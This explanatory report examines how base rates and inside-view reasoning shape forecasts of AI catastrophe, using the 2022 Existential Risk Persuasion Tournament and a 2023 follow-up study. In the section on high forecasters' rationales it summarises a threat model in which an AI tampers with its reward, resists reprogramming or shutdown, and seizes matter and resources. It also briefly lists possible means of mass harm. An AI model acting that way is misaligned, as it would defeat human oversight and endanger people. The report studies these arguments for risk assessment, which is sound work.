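# Base rates, inside-view arguments and estimates of AI catastrophe

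## What do "base rate" and "inside view" mean when people forecast AI catastrophe?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of how likely AI is to kill a large share of humanity, cause human extinction or permanently wreck civilization, usually by a stated year such as 2100. Researchers collect them in surveys and in forecasting tournaments, where participants give probabilities and defend them in writing. The estimates vary widely. In a 2023 study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, two groups' median estimates were still more than a hundred times apart after eight weeks of debate.

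Some of the disagreement about the probability of AI catastrophe seems to go with a difference in method. Some forecasters start with history and ask how often anything similar has happened before, and they tend to give low probabilities. Others start with the technology and ask what a very capable AI system could do, what it would aim at, and whether people could stop it. They tend to give higher probabilities. The terms for the two methods are about fifty years old and come from research on much smaller questions, such as how long it takes to write a book.

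### The textbook that took eight years

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. According to *Beware the 'inside view'*, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters after about a year of meetings, and Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

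Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about other teams that had started from scratch and reached the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40% of them had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team a little below average. The book took another eight years, and nobody ever used it.

A few minutes earlier, Fox had guessed about two years, like the rest. Fox already knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with the forecast.

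Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky later called the team's way of guessing the inside view. The members looked at their own case and extrapolated from the chapters they had written to the ones still to come. Fox's second answer was based on the outside view, which sets those details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. Those similar cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred among them, here 40% for failure. The base rate provides what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, the forecast to make if one knows only which category a case belongs to. The forecaster then adjusts it up or down for the details of the case.

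Fox was relying on his memory of a number of teams, and Kahneman says the close match with the eight years was surely a fluke and no evidence for the method. The claim is only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the team's own guesses were far from it.

### Why start from the record?

The inside view goes wrong mainly because people underestimate the combined chance of many unlikely mishaps, rather than because of stupidity or wishful thinking. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, freak weather or other setbacks. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report published as a paper in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky point out that each mishap may be unlikely while the chance of at least one is substantial. With ten independent mishaps, each with a 10% chance, at least one will happen about 65% of the time. People who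 think through a plan step by step don't notice this, and adding a bit of slack rarely makes up for it. Asking how long similar projects usually take avoids the problem, because the record already includes the effects of mishaps that nobody foresaw.

Kahneman and Tversky named the resulting error the planning fallacy. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo applied the idea to business decisions. They argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, neglect past statistics and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

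None of this means throwing the details away. The 1977 report has a five-step procedure for combining the two kinds of information. The forecaster picks a reference class, works out how outcomes are distributed in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and then pulls the estimate back toward the class average:

forecast = A + r × (I − A)

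Here A is the class average, I is the intuitive estimate, and r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which for this purpose runs from 0 (worthless predictions) to 1 (perfect predictions). Kahneman and Tversky give the example of an editor who expects a new manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor also believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so they convert the 80% into a rough value of r by doubling it and subtracting one, which gives 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If the editor's impressions were worthless, r would be 0 and the forecast would be 4,000.

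Nobody applies this formula literally to the probability of human extinction, but it helps show what forecasters disagree about. Those who think theoretical arguments about future AI have little predictive value are in effect setting r close to zero, so they stay near the base rate, while those who find the arguments solid set r high and move far from it. They may also disagree about A, because it is far from obvious which reference class advanced AI belongs to.

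Kahneman and Tversky anticipated this last difficulty. They write that some problems, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia, are essentially unique, so the expert has only the details of the case to go on. They add that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data on outcomes, and they suggest recasting the question. To predict England's share of the world market in some future transport technology, for example, a forecaster could start with England's present share across many technologies and adjust for the trend. Both sides in the AI debate can therefore find some support in the founding text of the outside view. Kahneman and Tversky call the neglect of base rates perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction, but they also place long-range questions about technology among those where a base rate is hardest to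 get.

Another objection matters more for AI than it did for book sales. A procedure that pulls every forecast toward the average will almost never predict an event outside all past experience, as an AI catastrophe would be. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional events only by wrongly flagging many ordinary cases as exceptional. That is a good reply for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, though it is less clear how well it answers the objection for someone facing a single high-stakes question.

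The error they documented was optimism about plans, and whether it carries over to AI depends on what counts as the plan. A detailed story in which AI destroys humanity requires many things to happen in order, so it resembles a plan that will probably fail at some step. But keeping increasingly capable AI systems safe for decades is also a plan, and it could fail in ways nobody has listed.

### Superforecasters

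The advice to take the outside view spread first among project planners. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how the outside view became "reference class forecasting". In 2005, the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use this method alongside their traditional ones.

It came to be applied to world affairs through a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the early 2010s. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited ordinary volunteers and was led in part by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) argues that the project's data are important evidence about how to make accurate predictions. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and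 experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024) that the volunteers were as accurate as experts in some domains, and maybe more so. The best of them, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions, became known as superforecasters.

Based on watching superforecasters, Tetlock advises breaking a question into parts, looking for a base rate for each part, adjusting cautiously for the details, and then seeking out other perspectives and starting again. This is why people associate superforecasters with base rates, though superforecasters may not all use them on every question, and AI experts may use them too.

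Superforecasters earned their record mostly on geopolitical and economic questions over short periods. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical fields such as AI or to distant dates. On the near-term questions in the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and the institute found that both had underestimated AI progress.

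### How "outside view" got stretched

In AI circles, "outside view" then came to mean many different things. After studying the forecasting research, Kokotajlo had urged people to use the outside view far more than comes naturally, but two years later he wanted them to stop using the term. His *Taboo "Outside View"*, which appears on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, lists what people had described to him as taking the outside view. The list includes using reference classes, extending a trend in economic growth, deferring to expert surveys or markets, averaging several methods by feel, correcting for a suspected bias in one's own community, and feeling that talk of AI doom sounds like science fiction. He guessed, from memory of hundreds of conversations, that about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

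His list for "inside view" is just as mixed, including both detailed causal models and deference to a few trusted people. One well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive is on both lists.

Reference classes earned a good reputation in research on forecasting, and Kokotajlo objects that a hunch gains undeserved credibility from that reputation when someone calls it an outside view. He gives the example of a person who suspects a bias toward early dates for advanced AI and so moves an estimate later. That person decides how far to move it by intuition, without using past cases. Kokotajlo also accepts a point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that a loose analogy is not a reference class. A proper reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance to the case being forecast.

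A mild objection is that most items on the first list involve looking for patterns and most on the second involve looking for mechanisms, a real difference that people may want a word for. Kokotajlo grants that the lists differ in some such way, but thinks one could shuffle the items between them and find other divisions at least as principled. Loose usage would also seriously confuse the question of whether base rates go with low estimates of AI risk. If "outside view" includes the feeling that doom is far-fetched, people who take the outside view will give low estimates more or less by definition.

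This report uses "outside view" in the narrow sense of forecasting a case from the record of a reference class, before looking at the case's own details. The inside view is forecasting the case from those details and a causal account of how things will unfold. An argument from mechanism is an inside-view argument that derives AI catastrophe from a chain of causes. For example, AI systems become highly capable, they acquire goals that conflict with human survival, and people lose control of them. This report does not use "outside view" for trend extrapolation, deference or general doubt, and refers to each by name.

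### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" also needs a careful definition, because studies have asked about three different outcomes. Two of them come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts. Hadshar reports that the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

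"Existential catastrophe" is harder to define. The philosopher Toby Ord takes it to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and much else. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects equating it with human extinction, partly because humanity will eventually die out anyway. Rosenberg and colleagues needed a definition precise enough to forecast. Their 2023 study counts extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which they define as world output below $1 trillion a year (about 1% of its 2022 level) or a population below one million, in either case beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which billions of people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI systems, though Ord's arguably includes it.

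A percentage for "AI risk" means little unless it specifies an outcome and a year. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction by the same date. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of catastrophe. Comparing that with the experts' 3% for extinction would make the two groups appear almost to agree, but the experts' figure for catastrophe is more than five times as high as the superforecasters'. Estimates can also be hard to compare because they cover different periods. Ord's run to about 2120 and the tournament's to 2100.

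### What a correlation would and wouldn't mean

A correlation between relying on base rates and giving low estimates means that the same people tend to do both. It doesn't explain why. Someone may look at history, find few disasters of this kind, and therefore settle on an estimate near zero. Or people who already think AI catastrophe is unlikely may choose whatever way of reasoning supports that view. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, take a similar possibility seriously for both camps. They find it less puzzling that neither side persuaded the other if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed.

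Or something else could explain both. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to work on it, and so to become the experts whom researchers later recruit. They would then differ from superforecasters in their training, colleagues and reading, as well as in their use of base rates.

The available evidence cannot easily separate these explanations, because it comes mostly from comparing groups of people and reading their written reasons. Neither the tournament nor the 2023 follow-up randomly assigned forecasters to one method or the other. In the follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues chose the two groups because their estimates were far apart, so the size of that gap partly reflects recruitment. Other differences between the groups are more informative.

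A base rate can also be high. The skeptics in that study relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, less intelligent species often died out, as large mammals did on most continents. Whether that is a sound reference class for AI is strongly disputed, but a forecaster who accepted it could take a strict outside view and still reach a high estimate.

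## How far apart were the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, and what reasons did they write?

Much of the evidence that superforecasters and experts disagree about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar reverses these headcounts, which can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.) Only about 30 of the experts counted as AI experts. The rest knew about other dangers, such as nuclear war, or about existential risk in general. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.

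The organizers recruited partly through blogs. A notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 222* offered $2,000 to $10,000 to people who were familiar with existential risk and could give about three hours a week for a few months. People recruited this way were not a random sample of people who know about AI, since they already knew about existential risk.

### Paying people to be right about 2100

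Forecasting tournaments normally reward people after the event, which doesn't work for a question about 2100 and works even less well for one about extinction, after which nobody would be alive to be rewarded. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

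For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a personal estimate and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would estimate. Those whose predictions came closest to the others' estimates scored highest. The hope is that guessing a careful group's answer takes much the same work as finding the right one. But a forecaster can also score well just by knowing what forecasters tend to believe.

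The organizers also offered prizes for good written reasons, which they called rationales, and bonuses to people who both wrote persuasively and predicted other participants' forecasts well. Forecasters worked in teams and revised their estimates and rationales over four stages. They could make changes until October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The medians

These are the median forecasts for AI, with about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answering.

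| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 humans left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for catastrophe by 2100 is 5.6 times the superforecasters', and their figure for extinction is 7.9 times as high. For 2030, the ratios are 35 and 200. In proportional terms, the two groups disagreed most about the near future, although both thought disaster by 2030 very unlikely. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different views about how soon dangerous AI could exist. But ratios between tiny probabilities are unreliable, because someone who thinks an event is practically impossible might type one in ten thousand or one in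 a million without a firm opinion about which is right.

The 2100 figures also show roughly where the disagreement about extinction comes from. Leaving aside a slow decline that never kills a tenth of humanity within five years, AI extinction requires an AI catastrophe first, so

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given catastrophe)

The last term is about 0.38 / 2.13, or 18%, for superforecasters and 3 / 12, or 25%, for AI experts. These results are fairly close, though dividing one median by another gives only a rough idea of what individuals believed. The groups' extinction estimates differ by a factor of 7.9, which splits into a factor of 5.6 for whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity and a factor of only 1.4 for whether it would then kill nearly everyone else. The groups therefore seem to disagree mostly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, even though much of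 the argument in their rationales was about survivors.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The gap between the groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war.

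The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100 was well above whatever base rate they started from, so they hadn't simply dismissed the risk because humans have never gone extinct. It was almost 90 times their median for extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which was 0.0043%. Natural risks have the longest historical record. The AI figure was also five times their median for extinction from nuclear war, which was 0.074%. For catastrophe, they ranked nuclear war higher, at 4% compared with 2.13% for AI.

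The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, assign 100 new researchers, and split $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything. In surveys before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI for the $50 billion in the second survey. Hadshar suggests that they may have seen AI as underfunded at the margin.

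### Was it just a disagreement about timing?

A forecaster might give a low estimate because advanced AI seems far off, or because it seems unlikely to kill everyone even if it arrives. After the tournament, the institute asked 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts a question that should distinguish between these reasons. It asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as profoundly.

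In the tournament, the superforecasters in this survey had given AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.225%, and the AI experts had given it 2%. When they assumed AGI, the medians were 1% and 6%. The ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six, which suggests that disagreement about when AGI would arrive was not the main reason their forecasts differed. When participants instead assumed that world output had jumped 15% above its previous peak within a year, the medians were 1% and 3%, which is closer but still a factor of three apart.

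Hadshar concludes from these answers that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of AI extinction once they assume AGI. That may be too strong, because the two questions differ. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction and didn't specify a cause. Across the whole tournament, the median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, exactly the figures the survey got with AGI assumed. Respondents probably had AI in mind, since they had just been told to imagine AGI. But assuming AGI may have changed their minds very little, and the apparent jump may come mostly from including other causes of extinction.

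### What the low forecasters wrote

Nine teams each summarized the arguments their members had made. They usually linked an argument to "lower" or "higher" forecasts, without specifying whether a superforecaster or an expert had made it. The summaries show which arguments the forecasters made, but not how much any one argument changed anyone's forecast.

Some forecasters who gave low probabilities appealed directly to base rates. One team thought the logistics of killing nearly everyone made extinction very improbable "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate." It's hard to know which events that base rate would count, since humans have never gone extinct, and the absence of past extinctions is compatible with a wide range of small probabilities.

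Several teams used a better reference class when they wrote about the arrival of AGI. They cited the record of AI predictions, which goes back decades and contains many failures. One team mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bold claims about impending AGI. Another wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts "have erred on the side of extreme optimism," and recommended treating expert forecasts in general skeptically. This is the outside view in the strict sense, because there are real cases to count. But it bears on when AGI arrives and gives no direct information about what AGI would do.

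Low forecasters also expected slower change for technical reasons. They thought deep learning, the method behind recent AI, might have limits that more data and computing power couldn't overcome, and that AGI would need at least one fundamental breakthrough. One team added that criminals, hostile states and protesters would attack AI systems, for instance by poisoning their training data, and that these attacks would slow development or even temporarily reverse it.

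The most common argument against extinction was that "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult." One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who need nothing from the rest of civilization. An AI would have to hunt these people down one group at a time and would gain almost nothing by it. Another team compared them to raccoons, since a hostile AGI would have no reason to exterminate animals that pose no threat to it. A third listed the armed forces that would try to stop an AI while it was still acquiring mines, chip factories and robots.

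Forecasters who gave low estimates also doubted the earlier steps. They expected people to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, because AI would add danger without any useful gain in speed. They expected laws to follow if AI became threatening, and thought AI systems might help check one another. One team wondered why an AGI would fight over the Earth when space has far more resources.

These arguments reach a low number by taking the inside view, not by using a base rate. They reason about what an AI would want, what it could do and how people would respond. One team made the absence of a base rate part of its case. It wrote that interest in AI safety was growing and might produce breakthroughs, and that people tend to underestimate defense in "highly uncertain scenarios without a base rate."

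### What the high forecasters wrote

Forecasters who gave high estimates usually started with recent progress in AI. One listed PaLM, Minerva, AlphaCode and Imagen, systems whose abilities included solving mathematics problems, writing programs and making pictures. This forecaster thought most researchers ten years earlier would have given such abilities very low odds by 2022. Others argued that if computing grew over the next 78 years at even a fraction of its rate over the previous 78, it would be far more powerful within a couple of decades.

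One team gave a fairly complete account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In outline, it argued that developers train an AI to maximize a numerical reward, and that a capable enough system will find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it as intended. People who noticed would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down. The AI would know this, so it could protect its reward only by making sure that people couldn't interfere. The team thought this would probably be catastrophic. It added that storing an ever larger reward would take ever more computing power, until the AI was turning all available matter into computers.

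A skeptic can dispute almost any of these steps. The system may not pursue the number itself, people may notice early, or the AI may not be strong enough to resist. But the argument doesn't require the AI to hate anyone, so the common reply that AI systems won't have "ill intent" doesn't address it.

The teams suggested many ways an AI could kill people, including engineered pathogens, nuclear war, self-replicating nanobots and control of supply chains. One team raised objections to several of its own suggestions, noting that designing a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and that an AI might need help from the people it meant to kill. Forecasters with high estimates replied that AGI could develop "technologies not currently contemplated." That may be true, but it's hard to debate, because nobody can estimate how well an unknown technology would work, and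 those with low estimates can't show that it wouldn't.

They answered the point about remote peoples better by dropping the assumption that the AI is trying to kill them. One team imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Another imagined one that cools the planet because servers run better in the cold. Living deep in a jungle would not protect anyone from either. Both examples are strange, and the team with the cold servers mistakenly listed its argument among the reasons for a low forecast. But they show that the logistics of killing everyone, which are a strong reason for a low forecast if extinction requires a deliberate hunt, matter much less if it could be a side effect of changing the whole environment.

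Forecasters who gave high estimates also worried about how people would act. They argued that militaries want faster decisions and might hand some of them to AI, that companies want profits, and that many people will discount the threat because it sounds odd. One team thought a single careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Forecasters also cited track records. One team cited a tournament on the forecasting platform Hypermind, in which forecasters had predicted too little progress on most AI benchmarks but too much on the only one related to safety. Forecasters with low estimates cited decades of earlier predictions that had overestimated AI. Both observations can be correct because they cover different periods, so a forecaster has to decide whether the last few years or the decades before them are the better guide.

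Much of the debate in the rationales was between rival inside views, not between base rates and mechanisms. Explicit appeals to base rates did appear mostly among the reasons for low forecasts, and long causal chains mostly among the reasons for high ones.

### People who worried about AI also worried about other things

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute describes these correlations as high. They are hard to explain if the disagreement is only about AI, because opinions about deep learning shouldn't affect anyone's estimate of nuclear war.

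A general habit of starting from base rates would explain the correlation. No nuclear war or engineered plague has come close to ending humanity, so a forecaster who relies on that record will give low probabilities for all such disasters, while one who thinks through how they could unfold will tend to give higher ones. But a gloomy temperament, a habit of using round percentages, or having friends who worry about all these dangers would produce the same correlation.

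The figures for nuclear war suggest that the disagreement about AI was less unusual than it looks, because the experts on each danger were above the superforecasters by nearly the same factor. A commenter on the institute's announcement points out that the relevant experts gave nuclear extinction by 2100 a median of 0.55%, 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI extinction, the ratio was 7.9. The gap in percentage points was much larger for AI because both groups' numbers were larger.

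The same commenter also finds this surprising because about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with only 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and takes AI risk very seriously. Its members usually consider nuclear war a much smaller threat to humanity's survival than AI. Toby Ord, for instance, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI. If the experts had simply adopted the movement's estimates, their nuclear estimate should have been lower.

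### The best guessers gave lower numbers

In both groups, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth had medians of 1.82% for AI catastrophe and 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts gave 3% and 0.24%, compared with 12% and 3% for AI experts overall.

There were only five of those top AI experts, so their medians could easily have been different. Hadshar says it is plausible that people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate in general, which would be a reason to give the lower numbers more weight. There is some evidence for this on short-run questions, but not enough on long-run ones. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters were better than experts at predicting what superforecasters would say, but about equally good at predicting what experts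 would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, and that alone might explain their advantage.

Forecasters can also score well at predicting others' forecasts by accident. If people assume that others think as they do, someone whose own estimate is 0.4% will predict the superforecasters' median for AI extinction almost perfectly, while someone at 20% will miss both groups' medians by a wide margin, even if 20% is the right answer. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made this kind of error, overestimating other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This counts against them as judges of what others believe, but it is much weaker evidence that they were wrong about AI.

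Karger and colleagues also found that these participants stood out for extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They take this as support for their confirmation-seeking explanation, since a distant forecast is unlikely to embarrass anyone soon. That may be right, but someone who had carefully followed the argument from mechanism would produce the same pattern, because they could expect AGI, which didn't yet exist in 2022, to be very dangerous without expecting anything unusual by 2024.

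### Why did so few people change their minds?

Neither group changed the other's views much, even though participants had months to argue and could earn money by persuading others. According to an Astral Codex Ten passage quoted in a comment on Hadshar's post, the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, and most didn't want to change their answers.

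Several participants blame low engagement. One wrote that only about a third of their group took part in discussion, and that one member believed humanity couldn't end unless God decided to end it. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone estimating that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. A more positive participant thought the best discussions came in the later stages, but many experts had left by then. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

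Others criticized the format. Damien Laird, a participant, had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted that he had ever done so in a comment thread where people reply at different times. He kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the assumptions behind a disagreement. Another participant spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten most of the reasoning. That participant's teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Attention unsurprisingly ran short, since the tournament had 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

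These complaints are believable, and they weaken any inference that both sides heard the best arguments and rejected them. Bad discussion could have kept the gap from closing, but the gap existed before the discussion began. It also remained in the 2023 follow-up, after eight weeks of debate about AI alone.

Another possibility is that many superforecasters were meeting the detailed case for AI extinction for the first time, while working on dozens of other questions, and that a few months of part-time reading wasn't enough to absorb it. But the basic idea isn't hard to understand, and the team rationales cover most of the standard steps, including self-improvement, resistance to shutdown and harm as a side effect, so at least some people in each team knew the arguments. The summaries don't show whether the low forecasters had thought hard about these arguments or only skimmed them.

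A related complaint is that few participants were specialists in machine learning. The organizers had advertised for people familiar with existential risk, and only about 30 participants were AI experts. This is a good reason not to treat 3% as the opinion of AI researchers in general. It's unclear whether more specialists would have raised or lowered the median, or how much their expertise would have helped. One commenter under Hadshar's post argued that AI knowledge should count for a lot, because most people have a passable model of world politics from years of following the news but nothing comparable for AI. Another replied that a war between humans and a rogue AI is partly a question about weapons and geopolitics, on which people who build language models have no special authority.

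### Which group is more likely to be biased?

The case against the experts starts with self-selection. People convinced of AI risk are more likely to enter the field, and probably also more likely to answer an advertisement for a tournament about it. The large share of effective altruists among the experts is consistent with this. The dropout rate may be too, if the experts who stayed were those who took the subject most seriously. One commenter on the institute's announcement suspects that experts willing to join such an unusual project were also unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, and suggests giving future participants a personality test.

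This kind of selection makes the experts unrepresentative, but it doesn't make them wrong. If the arguments are good, the people who understood them would be the ones who went into the field, and selection would have gathered the best-informed judges. Selection only makes the experts' agreement with one another weaker evidence, because the judgments of people who joined a field for the same reasons aren't independent.

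Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, could also have affected the forecasts. The background material on AI risk included seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. A commenter under Hadshar's post suspects that this kept the experts near 5%, while superforecasters were better at resisting it. Another participant, who gave AI extinction a 22% chance, thought the published estimates had kept forecasts down because people took Ord's 10% for the extreme pessimist's view and didn't want to look even crazier. Anchoring may therefore have raised some experts' estimates and lowered others.

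A separate survey of the public shows how large such effects can be. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when the institute asked for percentages, and one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different example probabilities. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought tournament participants would be less susceptible, because most of the experts had already formed a view and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody had tested it. Even a much smaller effect could matter, because the two groups' estimates differed only by a factor of eight.

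There is less evidence that the superforecasters had a particular bias than that the experts were a selected group. The superforecasters are a close community who earned their reputation on short-run questions, where it is often right to expect things to go on much as before. They might wrongly apply that lesson to AI. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI will be an exception, which is the point in dispute. The selection among the experts is a reason to distrust 3% as a summary of what AI specialists think, but it doesn't show whether the true probability is below 3%, or by how much.

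### Superforecasters are only a proxy for base rates

The tournament grouped people by forecasting record and by field. It didn't measure how much each person relied on base rates, and comparing the groups' medians can't separate the effect of that reliance from the effects of other differences between the groups.

The label "superforecaster" may not fit everyone who was given it. One participant believed the organizers had counted them as a superforecaster and wrote that they were "really not" one. Another saw some baffling answers and got the impression that the selection hadn't been very strict.

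Some forecasters with good records give estimates higher than the superforecasters' 0.38% median for extinction. Combined predictions on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that one would kill more than 95%. The first figure is nearly twice the superforecasters' median for catastrophe. The second is five times their median for extinction, though they defined extinction much more strictly, as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. A commenter on the institute's announcement also named several forecasters with strong recent results, including the group Samotsvety, whose estimates of AI risk are above the average superforecaster's. The commenter admits to choosing only a handful of cases and to having high estimates too.

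A more direct test would compare forecasters within each group. If relying on base rates lowers people's estimates, superforecasters who rely on them heavily should give lower estimates than other superforecasters, and the same should hold among the experts. The test would require each person's rationale and estimate, and someone to code how heavily each rationale relies on base rates. The team summaries can't be used for this because they combine a dozen people's reasons.

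## What divided skeptics from concerned experts after eight weeks of argument?

The 2022 tournament left open whether better discussion, or more time spent on the case for AI risk, would have brought the two sides closer. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, partly to find out. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and then look together for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in March 2024.

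### Eleven people on each side

The organizers chose all the skeptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, had written good rationales and seemed easy to work with. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters and two were domain experts. To find the concerned group, the organizers first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. They wanted people who would put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe above 10% and could explain why. Several members of the concerned group also had strong public records of accuracy on short-run questions, so the study didn't simply set good forecasters against AI experts.

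The word "skeptic" can mislead, because many of the skeptics were worried about AI. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," wrote one of them, Gus. Another, Blake, thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance. (All the names are aliases. Those from A to K belong to skeptics and those from P to Z to the concerned.)

Participants could choose how much time to spend, within limits, and were paid for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the skeptics had to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on how AI could transform the world, and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. They therefore studied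 the case for AI risk much more thoroughly than they had in the tournament.

Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and tried to think of cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative.

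### The estimates before and after

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The concerned experts' median estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The two medians moved slightly toward each other, but the skeptics' mean fell.

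The highest final estimate among the skeptics was 2%, just below the concerned group's lowest, 2.4%. The skeptics' highest estimate was also 20,000 times their lowest, a far larger ratio than that between the two groups' medians. In percentage points, the concerned group varied more, from 2.4% to 55%.

The smallest estimates may not mean much. One skeptic began at 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million, then realized there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing the estimate in the next seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now, so the skeptic multiplied it by ten. The skeptic then multiplied it by ten again, to one in a million, but admitted that this second increase had "very little in the way of logic" behind it.

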